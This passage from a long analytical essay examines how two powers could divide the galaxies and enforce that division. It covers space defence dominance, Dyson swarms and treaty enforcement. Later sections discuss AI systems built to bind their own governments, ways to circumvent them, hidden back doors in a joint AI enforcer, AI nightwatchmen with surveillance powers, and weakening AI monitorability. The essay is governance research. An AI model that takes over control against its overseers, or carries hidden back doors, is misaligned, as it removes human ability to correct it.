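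What a weaker power could still lose depends on why it wanted its share. If its citizens mainly want long and comfortable lives, half the galaxies will provide them even if the other side wins every argument. If it signed to preserve its own way of life or idea of what is good, it could keep all 5,000 units and still end up using them as its rival would have.

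## Whether distance in space would protect each side's share

The thresholds for breach assume that a stronger side has the same chance of winning every part of the prize. But a power able to overrun its rival's cities in a day might be unable to take a galaxy that the rival had settled millions of light-years away. If space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it, a division could survive large shifts in power once both sides had occupied their shares.

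### What an attacker would have to send

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how humans could settle other galaxies with self-copying machines. The same physics would apply to an invader. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, which humanity uses in 19 minutes by Ord's estimate. Accelerating it to 99% of the speed of light takes as much energy as humanity uses in 13 hours.

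Equipment at home, such as a long electromagnetic gun, could supply that energy. But nobody at the other end will help an invader to stop, so the craft must carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to slow down that fuel. For a rocket,

*m*₀ = *m*₁ × e^(artanh(*v*/*c*) / *u*)

where *m*₀ is the mass at launch, *m*₁ the mass that arrives, *v*/*c* the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and *u* the rocket's effective exhaust speed on the same scale. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at about 0.57 for antimatter, 0.084 for nuclear fusion and 0.04 for nuclear fission. The table gives the launch mass needed to deliver a machine weighing 30 grams. They think that could be enough to start a settlement, since an acorn weighing one gram can build an oak.

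| Cruising speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of light speed | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | More than the mass of Jupiter |

The first to reach an empty galaxy needs to land only one self-replicating machine, which can then build from local material. A later invader must land enough to defeat everything that machine and its copies have built since. With fusion rockets travelling at 80% of the speed of light, each tonne of weapons delivered requires about 450,000 tonnes at launch.

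Dust makes the journey harder. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a millionth of a milligram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a probe with a cross-section of only one square centimetre, and they still launch 40 towards each galaxy to be reasonably sure that one arrives. The number required is e raised to the power of distance × cross-section × dust density, so it grows exponentially with each of the three. For the farthest galaxies it is about 31. If the dust density or the probe's cross-section were ten times as large, it would be hundreds of trillions. A warship could carry shields that a 30-gram seed could not, but it would also have to slow down the extra mass of the shields.

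### A war between two galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge analyses such a war in the 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, with one civilisation controlling the Milky Way and another controlling Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. They are about equally rich, have invented everything worth inventing, and cannot travel faster than light. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender, and could probably never wipe out a defender that had prepared. The war would last for millions of years or more and leave both sides poorer.

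Wiblin, who retold the argument in a video recorded in March 2026, describes three possible weapons. One is a set of lasers powered by every star in a galaxy, which might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. That would be enough to blow the Earth apart, which takes about 10³² joules, in a thousandth of a second. The victim would have no warning, because no signal travels faster than the beam. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still predict a planet's position from its orbit, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere.

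Missiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light. A missile from Andromeda travelling at 90% of the speed of light would give up to a quarter of a million years' warning if the defender saw the launch. The defender could then use a laser to push it sideways so that it missed, without having to destroy it. An invasion fleet would be even worse off, because its braking exhaust would point at the defender and be visible for thousands of years.

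In this account, an owner has to choose between getting the most from its share and making it hard to destroy. The most productive structures, collectors in neat orbits around a star, are easy targets. Wiblin suggests that a cautious civilisation would instead draw the hydrogen out of its stars and burn it in billions of moving habitats, which would yield somewhat less energy.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections to Millidge's physics. The largest is that laser beams spread as they travel. At distance *L*, a beam covers a spot of radius 1.22 × λ × *L* / *D*, where λ is the wavelength and *D* the width of the mirror. Near-infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a spot nearly 60 million kilometres across at Andromeda. To hit a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres, the mirror would have to be about 100 million kilometres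 wide, two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a width hundreds of times greater, which its own formula doesn't support for light of that wavelength. A civilisation with collectors around every star might be able to build the smaller mirror. Long-range lasers would therefore take far more resources, but the objection doesn't rule them out. The same limit applies equally to the telescopes an attacker would need for aiming.

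The critique also disputes that missiles are easy to deflect. Moving a million-tonne missile 100 kilometres off course in the last 4,000 seconds before impact would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the attacker would have needed about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much, to accelerate it to 90% of the speed of light, so the defender would still have an enormous advantage.

Magnetic sails are a better objection, since they could brake a ship against thin gas without fuel and so avoid most of the masses in the table. Millidge accepts this in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, but points out that the drag would heat the sail and make it glow, so the fleet would still be detectable. According to the critique, this is right, and Millidge's conclusion probably holds, though several of the steps towards it do not.

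### When the two sides are unequal

Millidge assumes that the two sides are equally strong. According to the critique, this makes the result circular. That objection matters a great deal for a division, because a division is meant to protect whichever side falls behind. One of Wiblin's readers asks what would happen if a civilisation were a billion years ahead and sent more missiles than its rival could deflect.

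The larger the defender's advantage, the further behind a side could safely fall. Suppose an attacker needs 20 times a defender's resources to win, and each side's strength comes entirely from the galaxies it has settled. An equal division between two sides would then tend to last once both had settled their shares, because neither would be nearly strong enough to conquer the other. But a side with less than about 5% of the resources could lose everything, so the small shares that most countries might receive would be much less secure.

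Even if both sides had equal total resources, an attacker could also direct the output of a thousand stars at one, and news of the attack might not reach the victim's other stars for centuries. This would be easier within a galaxy, where stars are a few light-years apart, than between galaxies. Wiblin says that the defender's advantage grows with distance and that attacks across tens of millions of light-years would be futile.

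Millidge allows two exceptions. A civilisation that hated its rival might attack even if it lost more than it gained, and a young civilisation could fall to a first strike before it had prepared. Every settlement would be young at first, so the second exception would apply to each galaxy for some time after its owner arrived.

### Whether conquest could still pay

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman, who has written about the long-run consequences of advanced AI, was more doubtful that distance would protect each side's share. He agreed that light-speed travel, dust and the defender's local supplies would mean that attacks required a lot of resources. But a star releases its energy over billions of years. If an attack used a thousand years of one star's output and won another star for a billion years, the attacker would gain a million times the energy it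 had used.

Defence dominance describes how much an attacker must spend relative to the defender, but a power deciding whether to attack would compare its spending with what it could win. It could spend 20 or even 1,000 times as much as its victim and still gain far more than it spent. The victim would have just as much to lose, but it couldn't use the next billion years of sunlight to defend itself this year. An attacker with many stars, however, could pool their present output.

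Shulman suggested that scorched-earth tactics could restore the defender's advantage. If a civilisation could release the energy of its stars quickly, for instance by putting them into black holes, it could use that energy for weapons and leave little worth taking. But a side that destroyed its share would also destroy its own future. The threat is believable only if that side expects to get almost nothing by surrendering, and a clever attacker would offer it more than that.

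Shulman said "I'm not going to say I know the answer" about whether stars and galaxies would be safe enough not to be worth attacking. His uncertainty seems right for neighbouring stars. The case for defence is considerably stronger for distant galaxies, but it assumes that no undiscovered technology changes the balance between attack and defence. Millidge says the outcome can't be predicted if anything can travel faster than light.

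### One Sun for everybody

Distance protects territory that a power occupies, but until the pause ended both powers would own their shares without occupying them, and both would live in the same Solar System. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and a fraction of a second between the two powers' capitals. Wiblin calls humanity maximally vulnerable while it stays clustered around a few predictable objects. He means attack by aliens, but two rival powers could reach each other far more easily than aliens could reach them.

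The Solar System's resources are also a source of power over everything else. As the forum post *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out, a country or company that acquired them could become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The Sun is a negligible part of all cosmic resources, but a side that captured all its light and turned a third of it into useful energy would collect enough in nine days to blow the Earth apart.

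Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, divides competition for the long-term future into three stages. The parties first compete for control of the Earth, using AI or self-copying machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy, and if nobody wins that, they compete for the galaxy. Stone guesses that about 70% of the outcome depends on the contest for the Earth and nearly all the rest on the contest for the Sun. Those numbers are very uncertain, but Millidge's arguments apply almost entirely to the contest for the galaxy, which would happen only if nobody had won earlier.

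A pause would postpone the contest for the galaxy, but the parties would still compete for the Earth and have to decide what to do about the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg show how quickly someone could capture the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, a collection of mirrors and generators in orbit. Automated machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet, turn the material into collectors, and use the extra energy to mine faster. Even if each batch of collectors took five years to make and place, the machines would finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years and would remove most of its mass in the last four.

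If the treaty allowed such work during the pause, a small head start could become a large advantage. When capacity doubles every *T* years, a side that starts *L* years earlier has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much as its rival while both are still growing. With a doubling time of one year, a three-year head start gives an eightfold advantage. The leader could also place its collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade its rival's collectors without crossing any agreed boundary.

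If the treaty banned the work until the pause ended, the same race would begin when the ban expired, between two powers that might already be very unequal. The weaker one would need 31 years of peace, or however long its swarm took to build, before it could send out settlers in large numbers.

A leader might also stop its rival from leaving the Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether someone could fill low orbits with fragments and so make launches prohibitively difficult for everyone else. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* argues that inspecting payloads would do much to prevent this, but that a powerful first mover might have much better ways to block launches. Armed forces have probably already studied how to shoot down missiles as they rise, and rockets carrying settlers would be similar targets.

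The magazine Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in space near the Earth away from attackers and towards defenders. A large constellation may be hard to disable, but that wouldn't stop a rival from building a bigger one, or from taking most of the Sun's light.

### How short the launch could be

Once a swarm existed, launching probes to settle other galaxies would take very little time. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm converts a third of the Sun's light into usable energy, and that half of this energy reaches the probes. The table shows how long the entire swarm would have to run to launch probes to every galaxy reachable at a given speed.

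| Braking method | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram machines | Time with 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of light speed | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, which partly explains why their totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion. The times depend heavily on the size of the machine. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. Dust inside the Milky Way might prevent a direct launch from the Sun, and the probes would then have to start from staging points thousands of light-years away, beyond the reach of any inspector on Earth.

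But if machines of a few grams or kilograms are enough, whoever controlled the swarm could, within a day, launch settlers toward almost everything in both shares. The other side's claim to its share would then depend on whether the settlers there chose to leave when its own machines arrived, perhaps millions of years later.

### Settling before deliberating

The powers could avoid this by occupying their shares first and deliberating afterwards. Distance would then help protect each share before anyone knew who would become stronger. The powers would have to agree on the division while they were still fairly equal, and share the Sun's energy long enough to carry out the division.

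Sending settlers out before the reflection would give up most of what the pause is for. The settlers, or the machines sent in their place, would carry today's values into every galaxy, and nobody could recall them. Deliberation between galaxies would also be very slow. An exchange with Andromeda would take five million years, so even a million-year pause would end before the first reply arrived. Forethought expects that separate civilisations would drift apart, and that some would do terrible things that their neighbours couldn't prevent.

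Settling first would also encourage a race for speed. A craft travelling at 80% of the speed of light needs about 3.1 million years to reach Andromeda, and one travelling at 99% needs about 2.5 million, so the faster one could leave 600,000 years later and still arrive first. Travelling at 99.9% would save about another 23,000 years. By Armstrong and Sandberg's equations, that last gain would require about 27 times as much launch energy if the craft used antimatter for braking. Each side might use that much energy for fear that the other would, and both would arrive at about the same time as if neither had.

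*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models how life might spread between galaxies, and suggests that fast strategies win most of the universe even if few civilisations adopt them. It is less clear how much they would waste. If a launch uses a few hours of sunlight, 27 times as much energy is a few days of sunlight, before counting the extra probes that dust would destroy at higher speeds. The waste would be far greater if settlers burned most of each star they reached to get to the next one sooner. Hanson has argued that expansion by short hops would favour settlers who do this. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that probes could go straight to distant galaxies, leaving only one or two generations for such habits to evolve. Forethought also finds the scale of the waste unclear, but thinks that in the worst case it could use up much of the future's potential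 value.

The powers could limit the damage by settling only a few nearby stars. Within 50 light-years, sending a message and getting a reply takes at most a century, so the settlers could still take part in a deliberation lasting thousands of years. But those stars would be the easiest to attack, and a settlement with its own swarm could launch probes to the rest of the universe before anyone on Earth knew about it.

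### Sending dormant custodians

Each power could instead send machines to occupy its galaxies, build enough to defend them, and then do nothing until the pause was over. The closest existing idea is Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes", which a government would send across the universe to stop criminals or dissidents from escaping and starting their own civilisations. The probes could remain unobtrusive and use almost no resources, and with good backups they might last indefinitely.

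Custodians would preserve far more choice than settlers, since they could leave nearly every star as they found it. But they couldn't be completely dormant, because a 30-gram machine can't defend a galaxy. It would have to build sensors, lasers and energy reserves, probably around many stars, before a rival arrived. People would have to decide how these machines should treat any life they found, and when they should use force, before the long reflection had begun to consider those questions.

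Sending them would also require an energy source that a pause would probably restrict. One antimatter probe at 99% of the speed of light would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in six days. Reaching four billion galaxies would require a Dyson swarm around the Sun, or around another star that an early custodian had reached. The parties would therefore have to trust each other with the swarm at the start of the pause so that they would not need to rely on trust later.

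Control of the custodians would be another weakness. If they obeyed the owner's government, a rival that conquered that government could order them to hand over the galaxies, despite the distance. If they obeyed nobody, the owner's descendants could never use what they had learned during the pause. A custodian might accept only orders that met conditions set in advance, such as proof that the owner had given them freely. But a message that had travelled for millions of years would be poor evidence of who was free on Earth. Forethought's proposal to put an AI nightwatchman aboard every probe is a more active version of the same idea and raises similar problems of trust.

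Sending custodians might also look like the start of an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg note that when each party takes territory only to deny it to others, one side's reasonable precaution is aggression to another, and everybody has a reason to go first. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) applies similar reasoning to aliens, arguing that a civilisation which knew others could arise would feel compelled to defend itself by settling every planet it could reach. This is a weak reason to shorten a pause, because the same paper measures the danger from other civilisations over billions of years and argues that they are probably rare if machines can rebuild intelligent beings from digital data. Two powers on the same planet would have much better reason to fear going second.

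### Launching together at the end

The option that interferes least with the pause is for nobody to leave until it ends, and then for both powers to launch at the same time. They could build a swarm together and split its launch time equally. Inspectors from each side would check the targets and contents of the other's probes before each side sent them to its own share. A few days' head start would matter little if each side went only to its own galaxies and a new settlement needed decades to build its defences.

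Better technology could still upset the division after launch. If both sides launched probes at 99% of the speed of light, one could later send faster probes to its rival's share. At 99.9%, a probe bound for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would have to leave within about two weeks to arrive first, while one bound for Andromeda could leave as much as 23,000 years later. Both sides would therefore need to launch at close to the highest speed they would ever achieve, or keep enforcing the division for a very long time after launch. A long pause before launch would help by giving their engineers more time to approach the physical limit.

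The bigger problem is that launching together protects neither side until the launch. If one side became much stronger a thousand years into a pause, it could seize the swarm or forbid its rival to use it, and the rival's title to 10 billion galaxies would not help it resist. The danger would be greatest in the last decades, when the swarm was nearly complete and whoever controlled it could defeat the other side on Earth and take everything beyond Earth.

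## Ways to enforce the division when no one stands above the parties

Distance would do little to protect either side's share during the pause, and the two powers have no court above them. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse suggests several substitutes. The powers could grow in step, so neither ever gained a decisive lead. Each could let AI systems hold its own government to the deal. They could also build a police force together or merge some of their institutions. All of these might work between equals, but a division also has to hold when one side has become much stronger.

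### Growing in step

Under balanced growth, the powers agree to expand in proportion, and each retaliates as soon as the other takes slightly too much. For example, if one built more solar collectors than its quota, the other could build the same number or disable the extra ones. According to Moorhouse, this works only if each side can observe the other's resources and weapons, no single violation can be decisive, and both are patient enough to prefer long cooperation to a quick gain. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites and inspectors for similar monitoring.

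A simple example shows how patience and decisive violations interact. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 5 units a year to each side, and every unit counts equally. A violation yields 2 extra units in the year it happens, after which retaliation cuts the violator's income to 4 units a year for good. Let *W* be the total weight a government gives to all future years, with this year weighted at 1. The violator loses one unit in each future year, so a government keeps the deal if *W* is at least 2. This condition holds even for a government that values each year a third less than the one before.

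Now suppose the violation also has a chance *q* of being decisive, in which case the violator gets all 10 units a year from then on. The government keeps the deal only when

*W* × (1 − 6*q*) ≥ 2

If *q* is 10%, *W* must be at least 5. If *q* is one in six or more, no amount of patience is enough, because a more patient government also cares more about the years in which it would own everything.

Inspectors would therefore have to catch a violation before it became decisive. If a lead of 20 to 1 were decisive, a side that secretly began doubling its industry would need a little over four doublings. If each doubling took a year, its rival would have more than four years to notice and respond. The discussion under *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes a guess that machines might turn asteroid material into solar collectors within days or weeks. If capacity doubled every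 two weeks, the rival would have about two months. According to the same discussion, a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by starting a Dyson swarm first, so inspectors would have to watch everyone who could reach space. Moorhouse's main worry about balanced growth is that a state might easily amass the decisive technologies in secret.

The powers could make a decisive lead harder to achieve by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles so that the United States and the Soviet Union could always hurt each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar system for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage it. In space, each power could keep its collectors where the other could hit them.

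The balance would not need to be exact. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably not be disempowered even if the United States reached artificial superintelligence (ASI) first, as long as China's AI always stayed nearly as good. But balanced growth offers no protection once a large gap opens. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, by giving six months' notice.

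Balanced growth also gives up one attraction of a division, which was that each side could grow as fast as it liked during the pause. If one power could grow a tenth of a percentage point faster than its rival each year, it would have to forgo about 63% of its potential size after a thousand years to stay level. Its government would have a strong incentive to cheat, or to argue that the agreed balance was out of date.

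### Threatening war over a distant share

Suppose the balance fails, and the stronger power begins sending settlers into its rival's half of the galaxy but leaves the rival's territory on Earth alone. The weaker power could threaten nuclear war, but Jordan Stone doubts anyone would believe it would accept its own destruction over half a galaxy. Carrying out the threat would not be in its people's interest, and leaders who wanted to stay in office would have good reason not to make it.

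The 10,000-unit example supports Stone. A power that lost its share of space but kept its present territory would still have 10 units, worth 1 on the logarithmic scale, while the 5,000 units it was promised are worth 3.7. If defeat would leave it with 1 unit, worth 0, it should fight only with at least a 27% chance of recovering its share. If defeat meant annihilation, and it considered that as bad as keeping only a thousandth of a unit, it would need a chance of about 60%. A power that had fallen far behind would have no such chance, so its threat to fight would not be credible.

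The threat is more credible when the theft endangers what the weaker power already has, as capturing most of the Sun's energy would. The weaker power could also start with something much smaller than a nuclear war, such as disabling collectors under construction, and escalate only if the other side defended them. Such threats might protect each side's share of the Solar System, but they would do little to protect a galaxy like Andromeda, whose loss would not weaken anyone on Earth for millions of years.

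Retaliation also requires weapons that would survive a first strike. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, reject the view that a larger or more advanced arsenal lets a state compel its nuclear rivals. Both could be right, because a state with ten times as many warheads as its rival still has to fear the few rival warheads that would get through, unless it could find and destroy every enemy submarine. After a thousand years of unequal growth, the weaker side could hardly count on its submarines staying hidden.

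Moorhouse suggests that AI systems could make threats credible by retaliating even when it no longer made sense to do so. The Soviet Union built a crude version, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. AI could be more precise, answering a small violation with a small punishment. No leader would have to choose self-destruction, which would resolve Stone's objection. Pimpale's objection would remain, because a much stronger rival could destroy the AI along with its weapons.

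### AI systems that hold their own state to the deal

A government could also use AI to limit itself. In Moorhouse's version, each power builds the terms of the deal into AI-controlled systems that can damage its own state enough to make a breach unattractive, and each inspects the other's systems. The AI running a country's rockets, factories and armed forces could then refuse any order to take the other side's galaxies. Unlike a declining rival's threats, this safeguard could grow stronger as the state did.

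Tom Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, wants countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help crush them. This would bind the United States only if it could not attack those countries however hard it tried. To get around the AI's refusal, it might retrain the AI, switch it off, train a more powerful one, pass new laws, or send its army to destroy the data centres. Inspectors would therefore have to check much more than how developers had trained the AI, and Davidson compares their task to working out "who would win this civil war".

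An AI that merely refuses to help break the deal may not be enough to protect it. Suppose the stronger power has *k* times its rival's strength, it moves a fraction *u* of its own strength out of the AI's control, and whoever has more strength wins. If the AI refuses to join the attack but doesn't resist it, the power can break the deal once *u* is more than 1/*k*. If the AI fights on the rival's side, *u* has to be more than 1/2 + 1/(2*k*).

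| Stronger power's strength compared with its rival's | Part it must free from an AI that only refuses | Part it must free from an AI that fights back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 75% |
| 4 times | 25% | 62.5% |
| 20 times | 5% | 52.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 50.05% |

As the state grows, an AI that only refuses becomes easier to get around. A government 20 times as strong as its rival would need to build only 5% of its forces in secret to match that rival. An AI that fights back works at any ratio of strength, provided the government can't move half of its forces out of the AI's reach. But this AI would have to be able to defeat its own government. Davidson says that, in the pessimistic case, binding the United States would take "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI".

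In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States would lose very little, because it could still become as rich as it liked and conquering other countries is not important to it. Other countries would also cooperate with it economically and stop threatening its data centres. That reasoning is weaker for a division of space, because a government that promised away half the galaxies might be giving up something it badly wanted.

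Davidson expects states to hand control to such systems gradually, with no clear point at which the handover becomes irreversible. The middle powers would lose leverage with every year they waited, as the United States pulled further ahead. One reader of the post struggles to see how a handover could come soon enough to reassure the middle powers without being reckless.

In the meantime, a weaker state could hold something valuable hostage. Davidson suggests that allies who supply the United States with chips could demand kill switches on its data centres, to use if it later denied them access to its AI. Kill switches on solar collectors could protect a division in the same way for a while. But a fast-growing state could build new collectors without kill switches, and it would have good reason to find a way to disable the switches on its old ones.

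### A police force that both powers build

The powers might prefer building one enforcer together to trusting each other's AI. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military strong enough to deter either power, controlled by AI systems that enforce the terms and otherwise keep order. It could run the swarm around the Sun, check where every probe was going, and stop any headed for the other side's galaxies.

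A world police force has never been feasible, since any state that captured it would gain enormous power. Moorhouse thinks AI could change this, because both sides would help design the systems in control and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

The police would also need to keep up with the stronger power. Suppose each side gives the police the same fraction of its strength, and the police and the weaker side together must be able to defeat what the stronger side has left. Each side must then contribute a quarter of its strength if one is twice as strong as the other, and almost half if one is a thousand times as strong. If defenders have a threefold advantage, about a quarter is enough even in the thousand-to-one case.

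A large initial contribution wouldn't be enough. If the police began with ten times the strength of either power and never grew, a power growing by 1% a year would catch up with them in about 230 years. Both powers would have to keep contributing, and if one stopped, the police would have to be ready to use force before it outgrew them.

Even police with enough weapons could fall behind in knowledge. If nobody updated their software, they would face attackers with a thousand years of newer science. If engineers could update it, the power with the better engineers would probably write most of the updates and might hide a back door the other side couldn't find. Requiring both sides to approve every update would give the stronger one a veto, which it could use to keep the police out of date until it could defeat them. The police could avoid these problems by doing their own research and updating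 themselves, but then both powers would have to trust every future version of a system that could overpower them.

An enforcer might need fewer weapons if it controlled something everyone depended on. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would at first make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did. Six countries founded that community in 1951 to pool industries that France and Germany would have needed for another war. A body that controlled the supply of AI chips could punish a breach by cutting off the state responsible, at least until that state learned to make its own chips.

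### Merging the two sides

European countries went on to merge their trade policy and competition rules, and many adopted a common currency. Moorhouse notes that one explicit aim was to make conflict less thinkable by making the countries depend on each other. The United States and China could similarly merge institutions that do the same job in both countries. Moorhouse cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that rival powers develop the most advanced AI together, since they would otherwise race to build it.

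To enforce a division of space, the two powers might share one launch agency and one energy network around the Sun, with neither able to operate them alone. If the stronger side broke the agreement, it would lose whatever it couldn't replace, and that could deter it just as the prospect of a destructive war could.

Shared launchers and networks can enforce the division only while both sides depend on them. A power that had grown to 20 times its rival's size could probably build its own, while its rival still relied on the shared ones. Expected economic losses also don't always keep states in a union. Britain left the European Union in 2020, although most economists expected leaving to make it poorer.

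A complete merger would be harder to leave. If the two countries combined their armies, laboratories and governments, and their populations mixed, there would eventually be no separate sides for power to shift between. Dividing the galaxies into halves would then be pointless, because the halves would have no separate owners. Factions would compete to control the merged state, and the winner would control all the galaxies. Moorhouse wanted two powers to share the future partly to avoid such concentrated control.

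### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought published a proposal for enforcing rules after settlers leave the Solar System. Each probe would carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts. The AI Futures Project's supplement on space governance had already mentioned the idea in passing, and a few people had discussed similar ones.

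Forethought argues that a distant government could not keep order by punishing crimes. Past empires held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, as they did between England and Australia in the nineteenth century. If someone conquered an inhabited galaxy, nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and each would prefer that someone else use their resources to punish the conqueror. The enforcer would therefore have to be local and prevent violations.

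The nightwatchman would start with a decisive strategic advantage over the new colony and keep it. This might require monitoring the colony's industry and making sure that any new superintelligence either shared the nightwatchman's aims or could not interfere with it. The nightwatchman would let probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It would also stop the colony from seizing other people's property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that could destroy the universe. One such danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

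Some probes could launch without a nightwatchman, such as very slow ones or those that carry no self-copying machines. But Forethought wants the system in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or set off a universal catastrophe, because the probe's colony might be able to outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later.

This proposal comes closest to surviving a shift in power. However much a colony grew, its nightwatchman would grow with it and remain stronger. But Forethought asks for nightwatchmen to be 100% reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures across every civilisation and the whole future should be far below one. With one nightwatchman for each of the 10²³ stars that may be within reach, each one's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²³.

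If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single bug could disable them all, or turn them against the colonies they controlled. Using many designs would limit the damage from any one bug but make it more likely that at least one design had a serious flaw. Suppose each design independently has a 1% chance of such a flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance of losing control everywhere. With 100 designs, each used in 1% of the colonies, there is a 63% chance of losing control somewhere. Losing control of even one colony would be a disaster if it could destroy the universe, but much less serious if the main danger was one colony stealing from its neighbours.

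Forethought also admits that nightwatchmen would need extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial facility in each star system. Some people would value such a future less. The surveillance could end once everyone had settled the stars they could reach and the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, because a catastrophe in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. But ending it would leave nobody to prevent suffering within each galaxy.

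The rules could also become permanent before anyone knew whether they were good. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while people could find loopholes in rules that were too narrow or rewrite ones that were too easy to change. Forethought says it would probably oppose the whole plan without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

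The biggest difficulty for an early division is timing. Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before they settle the final rules, and is willing to delay the probes until they have. If the division were made before this pause, someone would have to enforce it while people were still reflecting. A nightwatchman that left with the first probes would be too late to prevent a war on Earth or a seizure of the Sun during that time.

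### Protecting titles and nothing else

The powers could try to avoid this circular problem with a much simpler guard that would start work before the pause and protect only titles. It would stop anyone from settling space early, taking more sunlight than the treaty allowed, or attacking the guard itself. When the pause ended, it would let each side launch probes only to its own share. It would not enforce rules about suffering, taxes or the best use of a galaxy, so people could still decide those questions during the pause.

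The guard would need a lot of power even to enforce its few rules. It would have to inspect every factory that could build self-copying probes and defeat any government that tried to launch them. Two states that wanted a limited guard would therefore have to create the strongest military force in the Solar System.

The guard would also need to identify who owned each share. Like a dormant custodian, it would be vulnerable if the stronger side conquered its rival on Earth and had a puppet government "give away" the galaxies. A ban on transfers during the pause would prevent the gift but leave the puppet government in charge of the share. The guard might therefore have to defend both countries' independence, which is a much larger job.

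The treaty could instead remove the reward for conquest. If one side conquered the other, the loser's galaxies might go to third countries or become a nature reserve, and the guard would keep the conqueror out. But someone would have to decide what counted as conquest, and a coup with foreign help could be hard to tell from an ordinary revolution.

Even a guard that only protects titles would involve a moral choice, because it would preserve whatever distribution the powers had agreed on. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to preserving a distribution that reflects wealth before advanced AI. Countries left out of the treaty would have even more reason to object, since they would face a force they could not defeat and had no part in designing. The two powers could reduce the problem by leaving some resources undivided and having the guard protect those from everyone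 until the pause ended.

The guard would not have to last forever, because it could switch itself off once both sides had settled their galaxies and built defences. But a pause of 10,000 years is a long time for any machine to run without a serious failure. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, the guard could have no more than about a one in 95,000 chance of failing each year. In the earlier example, a 49% chance of holding made an unreliable deal worth relying on. A 49% chance of lasting 10,000 years would allow a risk of about one in 14,000 a year.

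### When the powers would have to build it

Current AI systems are far from reliable enough for any of this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same tests, found that some of these properties are weakening faster than expected.

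If AI systems did become trustworthy enough, the powers could hand over their weapons to a joint enforcer in stages, which would be much safer than ordinary disarmament. Suppose each side has 100 units of military strength, and one has secretly kept 10 more. If both destroy 95 units, the cheat has 15 left and its rival has 5. If both give those 95 units to the enforcer instead, the cheat's 15 units face a combined 195, made up of the enforcer's 190 and the rival's 5. Hidden weapons would matter very little, provided that the enforcer worked and neither side had secretly gained control of it.

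The powers would therefore need much more trust in the enforcer, though less in each other's disarmament. The side with better AI researchers would also be better at hiding a flaw in the enforcer, so even a moderate lead in AI research could be dangerous while the two sides were designing it together.

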